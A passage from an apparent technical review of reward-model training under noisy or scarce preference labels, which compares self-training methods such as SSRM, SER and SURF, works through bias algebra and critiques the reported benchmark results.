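| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Accuracy hardly changes even when the shift affects every label, but the shift never reverses a preference. Each label moves up or down one point with equal probability, so +2 becomes +3 or +1, and +1 becomes +2 or a tie. A tie becomes a slight preference for one of the responses. A label of +3 can't go higher, so it stays the same half the time.

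The shift isn't systematic in the sense that matters for self-training either, because the coin toss ignores the content of the responses and so can't favour long answers or any other kind. Afsharrad and colleagues say the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. Because the same thresholds apply to all pairs, they could plausibly correct for an annotator who exaggerates every preference, but not for one who raises the grade only when the favoured response is longer. The experiment includes neither kind of annotator. It suggests that mistakes about the strength of a preference do little harm, whereas a wrong pseudo-label marks the wrong response as preferred.

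Random grades reverse fewer preferences than the percentage of replaced labels suggests. Of the replaced labels that originally named a winner, three in seven now name the wrong one, three in seven still name the right one, and one in seven is a tie. Randomizing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of the original preferences, a much milder corruption than flipping half the labels.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Shifting all the labels gave a score 3.8 points higher than shifting three-quarters of them, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance with 25% random grades as matching the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, where the scores are 65.5% and 65.4%, but on RewardBench the model lost 3.9 points. All these results come from one base model and one dataset.

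### A consistent bias does not average out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider errors that all point in the same direction. They hypothesize that people who label under sustained strain, such as after hours of reading distressing material, may start to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together.

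Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained annotator chooses response a. Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from strained annotators, for whom the probability is p₀ + δ. The reward model then learns from the mixture

p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

A Bradley–Terry model that fits this pair exactly has a margin of log[p̄ / (1 − p̄)], so the bias changes the margin by

Δr = log[p̄ / (1 − p̄)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

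With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the probability rises to 0.53 and the margin by about 0.12.

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this shift. With 100 labels on such a pair, the standard error of the observed share is 0.05, which is too large to detect a bias of 0.03 reliably. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.005, and the model learns the biased value precisely. Correlation between annotators makes the bias harder to detect. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 are statistically equivalent to only about 48 independent ones, but fδ is the same.

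Training a policy against the reward model can magnify the shift. The bias multiplies the ideal trained policy's odds of giving response a rather than b by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the change in the reward margin of a over b and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With λ = 0.1, a change of 0.12 in the margin multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

The values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, not measured from real annotators, and the evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation rather than preference ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis to audit and leave its size in real systems open. But the algebra doesn't depend on why the labels are biased, so it also applies to pseudo-labels. Random flips multiply the distance from one half by a positive number, so they can't change the winner,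 but a consistent bias can because it adds fδ.

Suppose that on some group of pairs, people choose the shorter response in 70% of comparisons but a seed model chooses it in only 40%, so δ = −0.3. If the seed model's pseudo-labels make up 90% of the training data on these pairs, the shorter response is preferred in a fraction 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.43 of the training labels, and the next model picks the longer response. Pseudo-labels can easily outnumber human ones, whereas the strained annotators in the example above supplied only a fifth of the labels.

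Some experiments inject errors that depend on the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a flip depend on features such as length. As the share of flips rose, accuracy fell sharply for policies trained with DPO and with SimPO, a related method, and less steeply for methods built to tolerate noise. The reward models above did better under random flips, which fits the argument about consistent bias. But these accuracies come from the scores implied by a trained policy, not from a separate reward model, so the kind of flip may not be the only reason for the difference. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both kinds on the same model and data, flipping labels either at random or by length so that shorter responses appear better.

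### When to trust the model over the label

If a reward model has learned the majority pattern despite the noise, it can help to find the wrong labels. Suppose a label is wrong with probability e and the model's choice is wrong with probability u, independently of each other. They disagree in two ways: the label is wrong and the model right, with probability e(1 − u), or the label is right and the model wrong, with probability (1 − e)u. The model is the better bet when

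e(1 − u) > (1 − e)u, which simplifies to e > u.

A model should overrule labels only where it is wrong less often than they are. If 20% of the labels and 10% of the model's choices are wrong, the label is wrong in 69% of disagreements. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, the label is wrong in only 37% of disagreements, and overruling it adds more errors than it removes.

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, discards labels that disagree with the model's predictions on similar examples. It works on single responses labelled good or bad. The penalty for matching a labelled example i to the model's prediction for an example j is the squared distance between their embeddings (numerical summaries of the texts) plus the loss between i's label and j's predicted score. An optimal-transport solver finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. It has to match only a share κ of the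 data, and training ignores the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the estimated share of wrong labels. The method therefore relies on correct labels agreeing with predictions on similar examples more often than wrong labels do.

With 20% of the training labels flipped, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error on HelpSteer's unmodified test labels from 0.083 to 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best existing methods for noisy labels achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.066 and 0.062. In the main experiments, the embeddings came from a reward model already trained on preferences, an advantage that a new domain may lack. This is less of a worry because gains on PKU-SafeRLHF were similar with Qwen2.5 and LLaMA2 embeddings.

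The accompanying theorem bounds the true error only on the examples that the solver keeps. Neither the theorem nor the claim that accuracy never falls guarantees that those examples represent the rest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels resemble a systematic correct pattern. If a length bias has mislabelled most of a group of similar examples, the few correct labels look out of place, and the solver may discard them.

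Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, let the model overwrite labels instead. They train process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. A language model continues from each step eight times, and the step is automatically labeled correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. These labels contain errors even without injected noise, because a continuation may repair a faulty step and still reach the answer, or all eight may fail after a sound step.

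A second language model first looks for continuations that explicitly correct the step, and these no longer count as successes. The reward model then trains on the filtered labels and scores every step. If its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. ProcessBench tests how well models find errors in mathematical solutions, using an F1 score that combines accuracy on faulty and fault-free solutions. The average F1 score rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 with the filter, and to 57.4 with both the filter and the iterative training.

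Xie and colleagues justify the overwriting by arguing that little noise remains after filtering, so when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the model. But the condition e > u suggests that with fewer wrong labels, a given disagreement is more likely to be the model's error, unless the cleaner labels have improved the model even more. The noise also wasn't especially low. In a check against human judgments, labels made with the same pair of language models were right only 69% of the time after filtering, up from 66.5%. The overwriting may have worked because so many labels were still wrong that a reasonably good model could correct plenty of them.

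In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use other models to judge the labels. Their reward model, which scores answers to questions about images, trains first on 470,000 pairs that they constructed and then on public preference datasets, which they clean as follows.

1. Several reward models vote on how strongly they favour the labelled winner. Among the pairs where the vote goes against the label, the half with the strongest opposition have their labels flipped.
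2. The reward model in training checks each resulting label, and the pair stays if they agree.
3. If they disagree, several multimodal language models compare the responses in both orders. The majority decides, and a tie removes the pair.

The initial data alone gave 79.4% accuracy across three benchmarks. Adding the public data without cleaning reduced this to 75.5%, while adding it after cleaning gave 80.5%. Most of the five-point benefit of cleaning therefore came from preventing the drop in accuracy, and the additional data contributed about one point. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had reported a similar benefit from flipping labels. The 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength hurt a reward model, and reversing their labels improved it.

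The vote helps when the voting models are right more often than the labels they overrule, and when they don't share a bias. It also adds judgments that the model in training didn't produce, an outside check that is missing when one model labels its own data in a loop.

### Errors that the model makes itself

The condition e > u assumes that the label and the model make mistakes independently. That is reasonable for injected flips, which researchers usually choose without looking at the model. Even flips that depend on length follow a rule fixed before training. A wrong pseudo-label, however, is the model's own mistake, so the label and the model agree when the label is assigned. If 20% of a pool's pseudo-labels are wrong, comparing them with the same model's choices finds none of the errors.

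Later models can disagree with the old labels, but their agreement is poor evidence that the labels are right, because systematic mistakes tend to carry over from one round to the next. Systematic and random errors can also do very different damage at the same rate. Suppose a seed model mislabels 20% of a pool that humans have also labeled. Researchers could train one reward model on the seed model's pseudo-labels and another on the human labels with a random 20% flipped. The second would probably recover most of the original preferences, because the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. The first could end up no better than the seed model, and the gap between the two reward models would measure how much more harm the seed model's mistakes do than random ones.

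## Experiments on response pairs whose human labels are withheld

Researchers can study the mistakes of a real seed model by taking a dataset in which every pair already has a label and hiding most of the labels. The labels they keep train the seed model, and the other pairs form the unlabelled pool. After self-training, they compare the result with the seed model and with a model trained on every label. The share of the gap that self-training closes is

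(self-trained score − seed score) / (all-label score − seed score).

If the seed model scores 60%, the self-trained model 75% and the all-label model 80%, self-training has closed three-quarters of the gap.

### SURF and simulated robots

An early version of this experiment comes from robot control. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, trained simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. The reward model gives every time step a reward between −1 and 1, and the score of a clip is the sum of its rewards:

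P(clip 1 preferred to clip 0) = σ(Σ r(clip 1) − Σ r(clip 0)).

The "annotator" is a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, which the simulator computes. It could label any pair, but the experiments limit the number of queries, from 100 for the easiest task to 10,000 for the hardest.

SURF generates pseudo-labels at every training step rather than in separate rounds. The current reward model labels a fresh batch of unlabelled pairs, four times as large as the labelled batch, and trains on those where its probability exceeds 0.99 (0.999 for three of the tasks). A wrong pseudo-label therefore lasts only as long as the model keeps making the mistake. The 0.99 threshold requires the predicted reward totals of two clips to differ by only 4.6, while the totals of two 50-step clips can differ by as much as 100.

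Before training on a pair, Park and colleagues crop each 60-step clip to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps. Both cropped clips have the same length, because a longer clip could collect more reward by lasting longer. The model assigns the pseudo-label to the full clips and then trains on the cropped ones, which assumes that a small shift in time wouldn't change an annotator's choice. The theorem on expansion relies on this kind of consistency.

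In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the same method without pseudo-labels or cropping, had needed 2,500 in its own earlier paper. With equal numbers of comparisons, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks and matched the true-reward agent on four of them. Each result averages five runs. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own and worked best together. Thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 gave similar results, while 0.95 did worse. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons.

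The simulator provides the true reward, so Park and colleagues could measure whether the robot actually did the task without relying on another model's judgment. There is no comparable measure for an essay or a piece of advice. The scripted annotator is also much easier to learn from than a person because it never errs and always chooses according to one fixed reward function. The seed model's mistakes therefore come only from being trained on too few comparisons. Park and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators would be preferable, but explain that using them would make the evaluation slower and less exact.

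### Semi-supervised reward modelling, round by round

Yifei He and colleagues applied the method to language models and called it semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM). They combined eight public preference datasets into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. For Llama3-8B, they kept one label in sixteen.

1. They trained the model once through the 43,750 labelled pairs. This seed model scored 68.83 on RewardBench.
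2. The seed model labelled the other 656,000 or so pairs. About 51,000 of its choices, or 8%, had a probability of at least 0.8 and stayed in the training data.
3. They went back to the original Llama3-8B and trained it on the human labels and these pseudo-labels together. The score rose to 78.98.
4. The new model relabelled the whole pool. This time 247,000 pseudo-labels passed the threshold, and the next model scored 82.78.
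5. In the last round, 308,000 pseudo-labels passed, a little under half of the pool. The final model scored 84.19.

A model trained on all the labels scored 86.21, so self-training closed 88% of the gap. He and colleagues restarted from the original model in each round because a language model trained repeatedly on the same pairs tends to overfit.

The gains shrank from 10.2 points in the first round to 3.8 in the second and 1.4 in the third. Gemma-2B, a smaller model that began with 175,000 labels, scored 52.44 before self-training and 55.34, 62.24 and 62.54 after the three rounds, compared with 65.76 when trained on all the labels. Self-training closed 76% of that gap, but the model barely improved in the third round, when the number of pseudo-labels above the threshold also stopped growing. He et al. think the model had reached its capacity.

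In an appendix to their paper, Llama3-8B trained on a quarter of the labels, without self-training, scored 83.72. Self-training from a sixteenth of the labels therefore did slightly better than training on four times as many. It saved about 131,000 human comparisons, which would cost between $13,000 and $92,000 at 10 to 70 cents each.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. In the same figure, Llama3-8B trained on a quarter of the labels was already within 2.5 points of the all-label score, so self-training could have added very little. He and colleagues said they chose the smaller seed set because it left more room for improvement. That is a sensible way to test whether the method works at all, but it means 15 points is a poor guide to what a project with plenty of labels should expect.

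They varied the share of labels more systematically with Gemma-2B, from one-sixteenth to all of them, and ran one round of self-training each time. The score rose steadily with more labels, and the model with half the labels scored nearly as high as the model with all of them.

### Calibration and the resulting policy

He and colleagues also used the hidden labels to check the model's probabilities. The Gemma-2B seed model was underconfident. For probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, its choices were right more often than the probabilities implied. It gave most correct answers a probability close to 0.5. After three rounds, its calibration curve was much nearer the diagonal, especially at high confidence, and it gave the correct answers higher probabilities.

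He and colleagues take this as evidence that the model hadn't simply become more confidently wrong, and for this seed model it is good evidence. But a hard pseudo-label always pushes the model towards more certainty, which corrects a seed model that starts out underconfident but would make an overconfident one more overconfident.

To test the effect on a policy, He and colleagues had the seed model and the self-trained model label the same pairs, then trained a Gemma-2B policy on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 graded the policies out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. The policy scored 1.41 before this training, 1.76 with the seed model's labels and 2.29 with the self-trained model's. Better labels produced a better policy, although 2.29 is still a very low score. They didn't train a policy on the original labels, so the test doesn't show how much of the possible improvement self-training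 achieved.

### Gains and losses by category

RewardBench averages four categories, and the averages above conceal some large movements.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no preference training | 44.69 | 53.29 | 59.15 | 50.82 | 51.99 |
| Llama3-8B, seed | 96.09 | 40.79 | 62.37 | 76.11 | 68.83 |
| Llama3-8B, three rounds | 98.32 | 59.21 | 85.68 | 93.57 | 84.19 |
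| Llama3-8B, all labels | 98.60 | 65.35 | 88.81 | 92.07 | 86.21 |
| Gemma-2B, no preference training | 52.51 | 50.00 | 42.36 | 48.50 | 48.34 |
| Gemma-2B, seed | 90.78 | 35.96 | 31.38 | 51.61 | 52.44 |
| Gemma-2B, three rounds | 94.41 | 35.65 | 53.79 | 66.33 | 62.54 |
| Gemma-2B, all labels | 94.97 | 37.50 | 61.76 | 68.81 | 65.76 |
| PairRM, as released | 90.22 | 53.29 | 39.80 | 48.80 | 58.03 |
| PairRM, three rounds | 91.51 | 42.98 | 88.91 | 57.09 | 70.12 |

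PairRM is a small reward model that its developers had already trained on preferences. He et al. gave it no new human labels and had it label pairs from a separate dataset, keeping 281,000 of them in the last round. Its average score across four categories rose by 12 points, although its Chat Hard score fell by 10. The gain in Safety accounts for the whole rise, because the changes in the other three categories roughly cancel out.

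He et al. suggest that PairRM's original training data was short of safety examples and that the unlabelled pairs filled the gap. That can't be the full explanation, since an unlabelled pair doesn't indicate which response is safer. PairRM chose correctly on only 40% of the Safety items, so many of its own labels on similar pairs were probably wrong. Its confident choices may have been much more accurate than the rest, or something it learned from other pairs may have carried over to safety. Counting the correct pseudo-labels on safety prompts would help decide between these explanations.

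He and colleagues attribute the losses on Chat Hard to response length. The better response tends to be longer in Chat and shorter in Chat Hard, so a model that comes to favour long responses improves on Chat and gets worse on Chat Hard. They argue that small models have less capacity to learn when to prefer longer responses and when to prefer shorter ones.

Gemma-2B fits this explanation, but self-training didn't cause its loss. Training on human labels lowered its Chat Hard score from 50.00 to 35.96 and raised its Chat score by 38 points. Three rounds of self-training then left Chat Hard almost unchanged, at 35.65. Even with all 700,000 labels it reached only 37.50, so the weakness seems to come from the labelled data or the model's size. For PairRM, self-training itself lowered the Chat Hard score, and it raised the Chat score very little. This matches the invented length example, in which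 overall accuracy rises while accuracy on one group of pairs falls. Sorting the test items by whether the better response is longer or shorter would test the explanation directly, but He and colleagues don't report doing so.

Llama3-8B recovered from a similar early loss. Its Chat Hard score fell to 40.79 after the supervised step, then rose to 52.85 and 64.04 in the first two rounds of self-training. It fell to 59.21 in the third round, though the overall average was still rising, so the second-round model was better for Chat Hard questions.

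Gemma-2B's scores were most erratic in reasoning, dropping from 51.61 to 41.37 in the first round and then rising to 68.10 in the second. That rise accounts for nearly all of the 6.9-point gain in the average, which He and colleagues cite as evidence that repeated rounds help. The gain may come from the extra round, but swings this large could also reflect chance differences between training runs.

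### Self-evolved reward learning

Self-evolved reward learning (SER), developed by Huang, Fan and colleagues, uses a reward model that scores each answer separately. A logistic function converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the answer is good. The seed model trains on 15% of the labels set aside for reward modelling, or about 11,500 pairs for the helpful part of HH-RLHF.

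In every round, the current model scores the unlabelled pairs and the method follows one of three rules.

- **Status 1.** If enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, the model trains on those pairs.
- **Status 2.** If there are too few such pairs but enough whose scores differ by at least 0.3, the model trains on pairs with a large difference.
- **Stop.** If neither condition holds, self-training ends.

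On HH-RLHF, 600 pairs counted as enough. A pair of answers with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 qualifies under Status 1, because one answer counts as good and the other as bad. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 qualifies only under Status 2, because both answers count as good and the model has to rank them.

Huang and colleagues describe Status 2 as the harder task, meant for subtle differences between answers of similar quality, but the thresholds don't quite match that description. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 0.55 and 0.45 give the better answer a 60% chance of being preferred, while the difference of 0.3 required in Status 2 gives it at least a 77% chance. Status 2 therefore requires a more confident prediction, although it does allow pairs where both answers are good or both are bad.

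A 60% chance is a much more lenient requirement than SSRM's 80% or SURF's 99%. Huang and colleagues tried three values for each threshold and chose the most lenient every time because it gave the most consistent improvement. Measuring improvement takes labelled pairs, so a project with few labels would have to set some aside for this tuning. Unlike SSRM, SER keeps the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds when it adds new ones, so mistakes from the first round, when the model is weakest, can stay in the training data.

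The retraining loss is max(0, Δ − margin), where Δ is a target margin. Once the preferred answer leads by Δ, the pair has no further effect on the model, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep increasing the margin.

### Results on four datasets

Huang and colleagues tested three language models on four datasets. Each cell below gives the accuracy on held-out pairs of the seed model, the model after SER, and the model trained on all the labels, in that order.

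| Dataset | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9 / 68.56 / 70.45 | 56.01 / 68.1 / 67.97 | 59.47 / 70.26 / 71.11 |
| Summaries | 58.01 / 68.42 / 68.61 | 55.84 / 65.49 / 63.56 | 63.2 / 69.19 / 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.54 / 74.46 / 73.92 | 61.4 / 70 / 71.3 | 66.5 / 72.69 / 74.53 |
| StackOverflow | 69 / 70.8 / 69 | 68.8 / 70.1 / 70.4 | 65.1 / 69.2 / 68.7 |

SER improves on the seed model by an average of 7.88 points and ends an average of only 0.3 points below the model trained on all the labels. On HH-RLHF, Llama3-8B closes 86% of the gap between the seed and all-label models. The seed model started only seven points above chance.

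Huang and colleagues break down the gains by round for every dataset except StackOverflow. On these datasets, most of the gain came early, with the first round adding 4.54 points on average. The second round, which also used Status 1, added the least. It lowered the accuracy of Llama2-13B on UltraFeedback, contrary to the theorem that accuracy never falls. Huang and colleagues conclude that adding more pairs of the same easy kind soon stops helping and can do harm. Switching to Status 2 in the third round brought further gains.

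SER does better than training on every label in five of the twelve cells, even though the all-label model is trained on human labels that SER has to predict. SER's selection may remove some mislabelled or contested pairs. The differences could also be due to chance, since they are small, at most 1.93 points, and Huang and colleagues give only one figure for each reward model.

StackOverflow contains more than three million question–answer pairs, with labels drawn from users' votes on answers, so even 15% is a lot of data. The Llama3-8B seed model, trained on that 15%, scored 69, the same as the model trained on all the labels. Self-training still raised accuracy to 70.8. The missing labels can't account for that gain, because adding them didn't improve the score. The gain could come from the selection of pairs, additional training or chance, and any of these might also contribute to the gains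 on the other datasets.

On RewardBench, the reward models that used UltraFeedback gained 6 to 14 points on Chat Hard after SER, so PairRM's loss in that category is not an inevitable result of self-training. The category scores are more useful here than the averages, because the averages that Huang and colleagues report don't match their category scores. For Llama3-8B, they report 72.3 for SER and 75.9 for the all-label model, but a plain average of the four categories gives 74.6 and 73.3, which puts SER ahead.

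### Policies and costs under SER

Huang and colleagues then trained policies against the reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. On MT-Bench, the Llama3-8B policy trained with SER won 116 comparisons against the policy from before reinforcement learning, lost 92 and tied 112. Against the policy trained with the all-label reward model, it won 96 and lost 114. The Mistral-7B policy trained with SER won 73 and lost 48 against the earlier policy, and won 61 and lost 45 against the all-label one. Most of the other Mistral-7B comparisons were ties.

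The policies rank in the same order as the reward models. The experiment doesn't include a policy trained against the seed reward model, so the improvement over the earlier policy might have occurred without self-training. He and colleagues compared against such a policy but left out the all-label policy. Together, the two papers cover both comparisons, but for different models and training methods.

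In an appendix on costs, Huang and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $0.67 and that SER costs about $0.10 per pair, because only 15% of the pairs need a human label. On HH-RLHF with Llama3-8B, they also replaced the human seed labels with labels from GPT-4o, at just over one cent each. SER then reached 67.64%, compared with 68.56% from human seed labels. If human labels add only 0.9 points, a developer might reasonably have GPT-4o label the entire dataset, for about an eighth of the price of SER with human seeds. Huang and colleagues don't report how that would compare. SER with 60% of the human labels reached 71.83%, better than the 70.45% from using all of them.

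### How far the design resembles real scarcity

None of these language-model experiments uses a very small seed set. Llama3-8B started with 43,750 labels, more than all of HelpSteer3-Preference, which took over 6,400 annotators to produce. Even the roughly 11,500 labels for HH-RLHF are far more than six medical experts or a single user could supply. Extrapolating these results to much smaller numbers of labels, such as those that Xu and colleagues test, would therefore be risky.

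Hiding labels at random also makes the task easier than it would be in a new domain. The labelled and unlabelled pairs have the same kinds of prompts and responses and come from the same annotators. If a dataset contains medical questions, the seed set contains some too. A hospital with no labels of its own would have to start from comparisons on other topics. PairRM comes closest to that situation because it labelled pairs from a separate dataset, and it is the model that lost ten points on Chat Hard.

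GPT-4, not people, produced the hidden labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset both papers use. A model that recovers these labels has learned to predict GPT-4's preferences, which may be easier for a language model than predicting people's.

The amount of training may confound the comparison. The Llama3-8B seed model trained on 44,000 pairs and its last successor on 352,000, so the last model took about eight times as many training steps. Training the seed model for longer on its own labels would show whether this matters. The risk of overfitting is a good reason not to use such a model in practice, but it would still be a useful control.

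Repeated runs would help as well. SURF averages five runs per result, while He et al. and Huang et al. report a single score for each reward model. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 10 or 15 points that appears in several models, but it could easily explain a one-point difference between a self-trained model and the all-label model. Claims that self-training matches or surpasses full human labelling are therefore much less secure than the claim that it improves on the seed model.

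The most surprising omission is the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. Both teams had the true labels, so they could have reported what share of the selected pseudo-labels was wrong in each round, and on which kinds of pairs. A rising share of errors on pairs where the shorter response is better would have been direct evidence of error propagation. Calibration curves and benchmark scores provide only indirect evidence.

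### Later reruns and successors

These papers date from 2022 and 2024, and newer language models have since replaced the ones they used. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) reran SSRM with far fewer labels as a baseline for their own method. They used 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a threshold of 0.8 and three rounds. Their unlabelled data had only one response per prompt, so they generated a second. They also evaluated the resulting policy instead of the reward model. The experiment is therefore more a test of SSRM in a different setting than a strict replication.

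The outcome was mixed on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with reference answers and a correction removes the advantage of length. With 611 labels, SSRM gave a Mistral-7B policy a win rate of 14.9%, compared with 17.0% for DPO on the labelled pairs alone. For Llama3-8B, SSRM reached 14.9% and DPO 12.1%. With ten times as many labels, the same method was ahead for each model. On MT-Bench, SSRM did much worse than DPO with both models, for example scoring 5.4 against 7.6 for Mistral-7B with 611 labels.

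DPO may not be the right comparison, however. The training settings Lee and colleagues list for SSRM include a target margin, which SimPO uses and DPO doesn't. With 611 labels, the settings match those for SimPO exactly. This suggests they trained the SSRM policies with SimPO. In three of the four cases, SSRM had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than SimPO trained on the labelled pairs alone.

Lee and colleagues also compared SSRM with DPO in medicine and business. In medicine, SSRM with 10,935 labels beat DPO for both base models, 13.1% against 11.2% and 12.9% against 7.8%. With 1,093 labels, it lost for one model, 6.0% against 8.7%, and won narrowly for the other. In business, with 125 or 1,255 labels, the two methods never differed by more than half a point. These results are roughly what one would expect if self-training depends on a competent seed model. However, Lee and colleagues had no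 particular reason to tune DPO as carefully as their own method.

*GRAM-R²* applied self-training on a much larger scale. After training on a million labelled pairs, the model labelled 500,000 new pairs in each of three rounds. It judged each pair several times and took the majority verdict. A confidence threshold then removed doubtful labels, and a separate model, trained on about 40,500 examples with written reasons, added a justification to each remaining label. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but it doesn't remove consistent ones, such as those caused by always favouring the longer response. On RM-Bench, the LLaMA-3.1-8B version scored 10.1 points above an ordinary scoring model. That difference combines the effects of the written justifications and the extra pairs.

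*ConsistRM* uses no human labels for training. A generative reward model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 if it favors the first response or −1 if it favors the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of its pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. For example, if five verdicts favor the first response and three favor the second, the current average is +0.25. If the earlier average is −0.5, the sum is −0.25, so the label still favors the second response. Including earlier labels protects against a bad round but makes an early mistake harder to reverse.

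Qwen3-8B, the larger base model in those experiments, averaged 70.9 on five benchmarks without further training, 72.5 after reinforcement learning with true labels, and 73.5 with *ConsistRM*. *ConsistRM* did better than true labels because it also rewards critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. With pseudo-labels alone, the average was 72.2, slightly below the result with true labels. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, pseudo-labels alone scored 70.3 and true labels 69.8. The two kinds of label were about equally useful, but neither added much to models that could already judge well. Qwen3-8B scored 81.6 on RewardBench before this training, whereas Llama3-8B, in the experiments of He and colleagues, started at 51.99 and needed 43,750 labels and two rounds of self-training to pass 80.

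## Experiments on single responses without a partner

The methods in the previous section label pairs of answers, but many large datasets contain only one answer per prompt. Developers compile these datasets for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate written answers. One of them, UltraChat, has about 208,000 examples, while UltraFeedback has 61,000 preference pairs. The medical datasets that Lee and colleagues used contain about 410,000 single answers and 109,000 pairs. A developer could generate a second answer to every prompt, but that takes computation, and the new answer may be so much worse than the first that the reward model learns little from the pair.

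A single response can be judged by comparing its score with a threshold, but only if a given score means the same thing on every prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Xu and colleagues give an example with two prompts. A reward model scores the preferred and rejected responses to the first prompt at 101 and 100, and those to the second at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 100%. But if each preferred response is compared with each rejected response, regardless of prompt, only three of the four comparisons are correct, because the preferred response with a score of 1 ranks below the rejected response with a score of 100. No threshold labels all four responses correctly either. A threshold of 50, for example, accepts both responses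 to the first prompt and rejects both responses to the second.

Subtracting each pair's average fixes the example. Both pairs become 0.5 and −0.5, all four comparisons come out right, and a threshold of zero labels every response correctly. But a single response has no partner to average with, so the model itself has to learn to give centred scores. PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, therefore adds a penalty to the training loss for each labelled pair:

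[(r⁺ + r⁻) / 2]²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty is about 10,100 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already used the square of the summed scores, which is four times this penalty, to make several reward models comparable before taking their median or minimum. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also pulls rewards towards zero, to stop the members of an ensemble from drifting apart.

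Xu and colleagues prove a bound that links centring to comparisons across prompts. Let m be the average score of a labelled pair. Then

cross-prompt loss ≤ pair loss + ¼ Var(m),

where the cross-prompt loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred response and a rejected response from two independently drawn pairs. To prove it, they split the difference between these two scores into the average of the two margins and the difference between the two pair averages. The second part is as likely to be positive as negative, so its first-order effect cancels, and the curvature of the logistic loss, which is never more than ¼, limits what remains. In the example, the cross-prompt loss is about 25 before centring and 0.31 afterwards, the same as the pair loss.

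The bound assumes that a preferred response to one prompt should outscore a rejected response to another, which need not be true. If one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two poor ones, the rejected excellent answer is better than the preferred poor one, and centring hides this.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that such differences between prompts can matter. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. With raw scores, six reward models selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the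 selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which shows that the subtraction removed some real information about quality.

HelpSteer2 is a more favourable case for centring. Differences between prompts account for almost none of the variation in its human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. PerSPL also predicts whether a user would prefer a response to a typical alternative, rather than how they would rate it, so the average quality of a prompt's answers matters less. PerSPL centres during training, not afterwards, so the HelpSteer result is more a warning about the assumption than a test of the method.

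Some methods learn the differences between prompts instead of removing them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without a term that fits each prompt's average score to its average human rating. For the larger model size, leaving the term out gave slightly higher pair accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the selected responses were rated 0.12 points lower on average. Pair accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether scores are comparable across prompts. Adding the term requires ratings, which many preference datasets lack. Another method is to have people compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model allows this, and shows that if scores are normally distributed, the expected score gap between two responses is larger when their prompts differ. However,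 these comparisons would use up human labels, and some would be odd, such as comparing a poem with tax advice.

### SSPO and its threshold theorem

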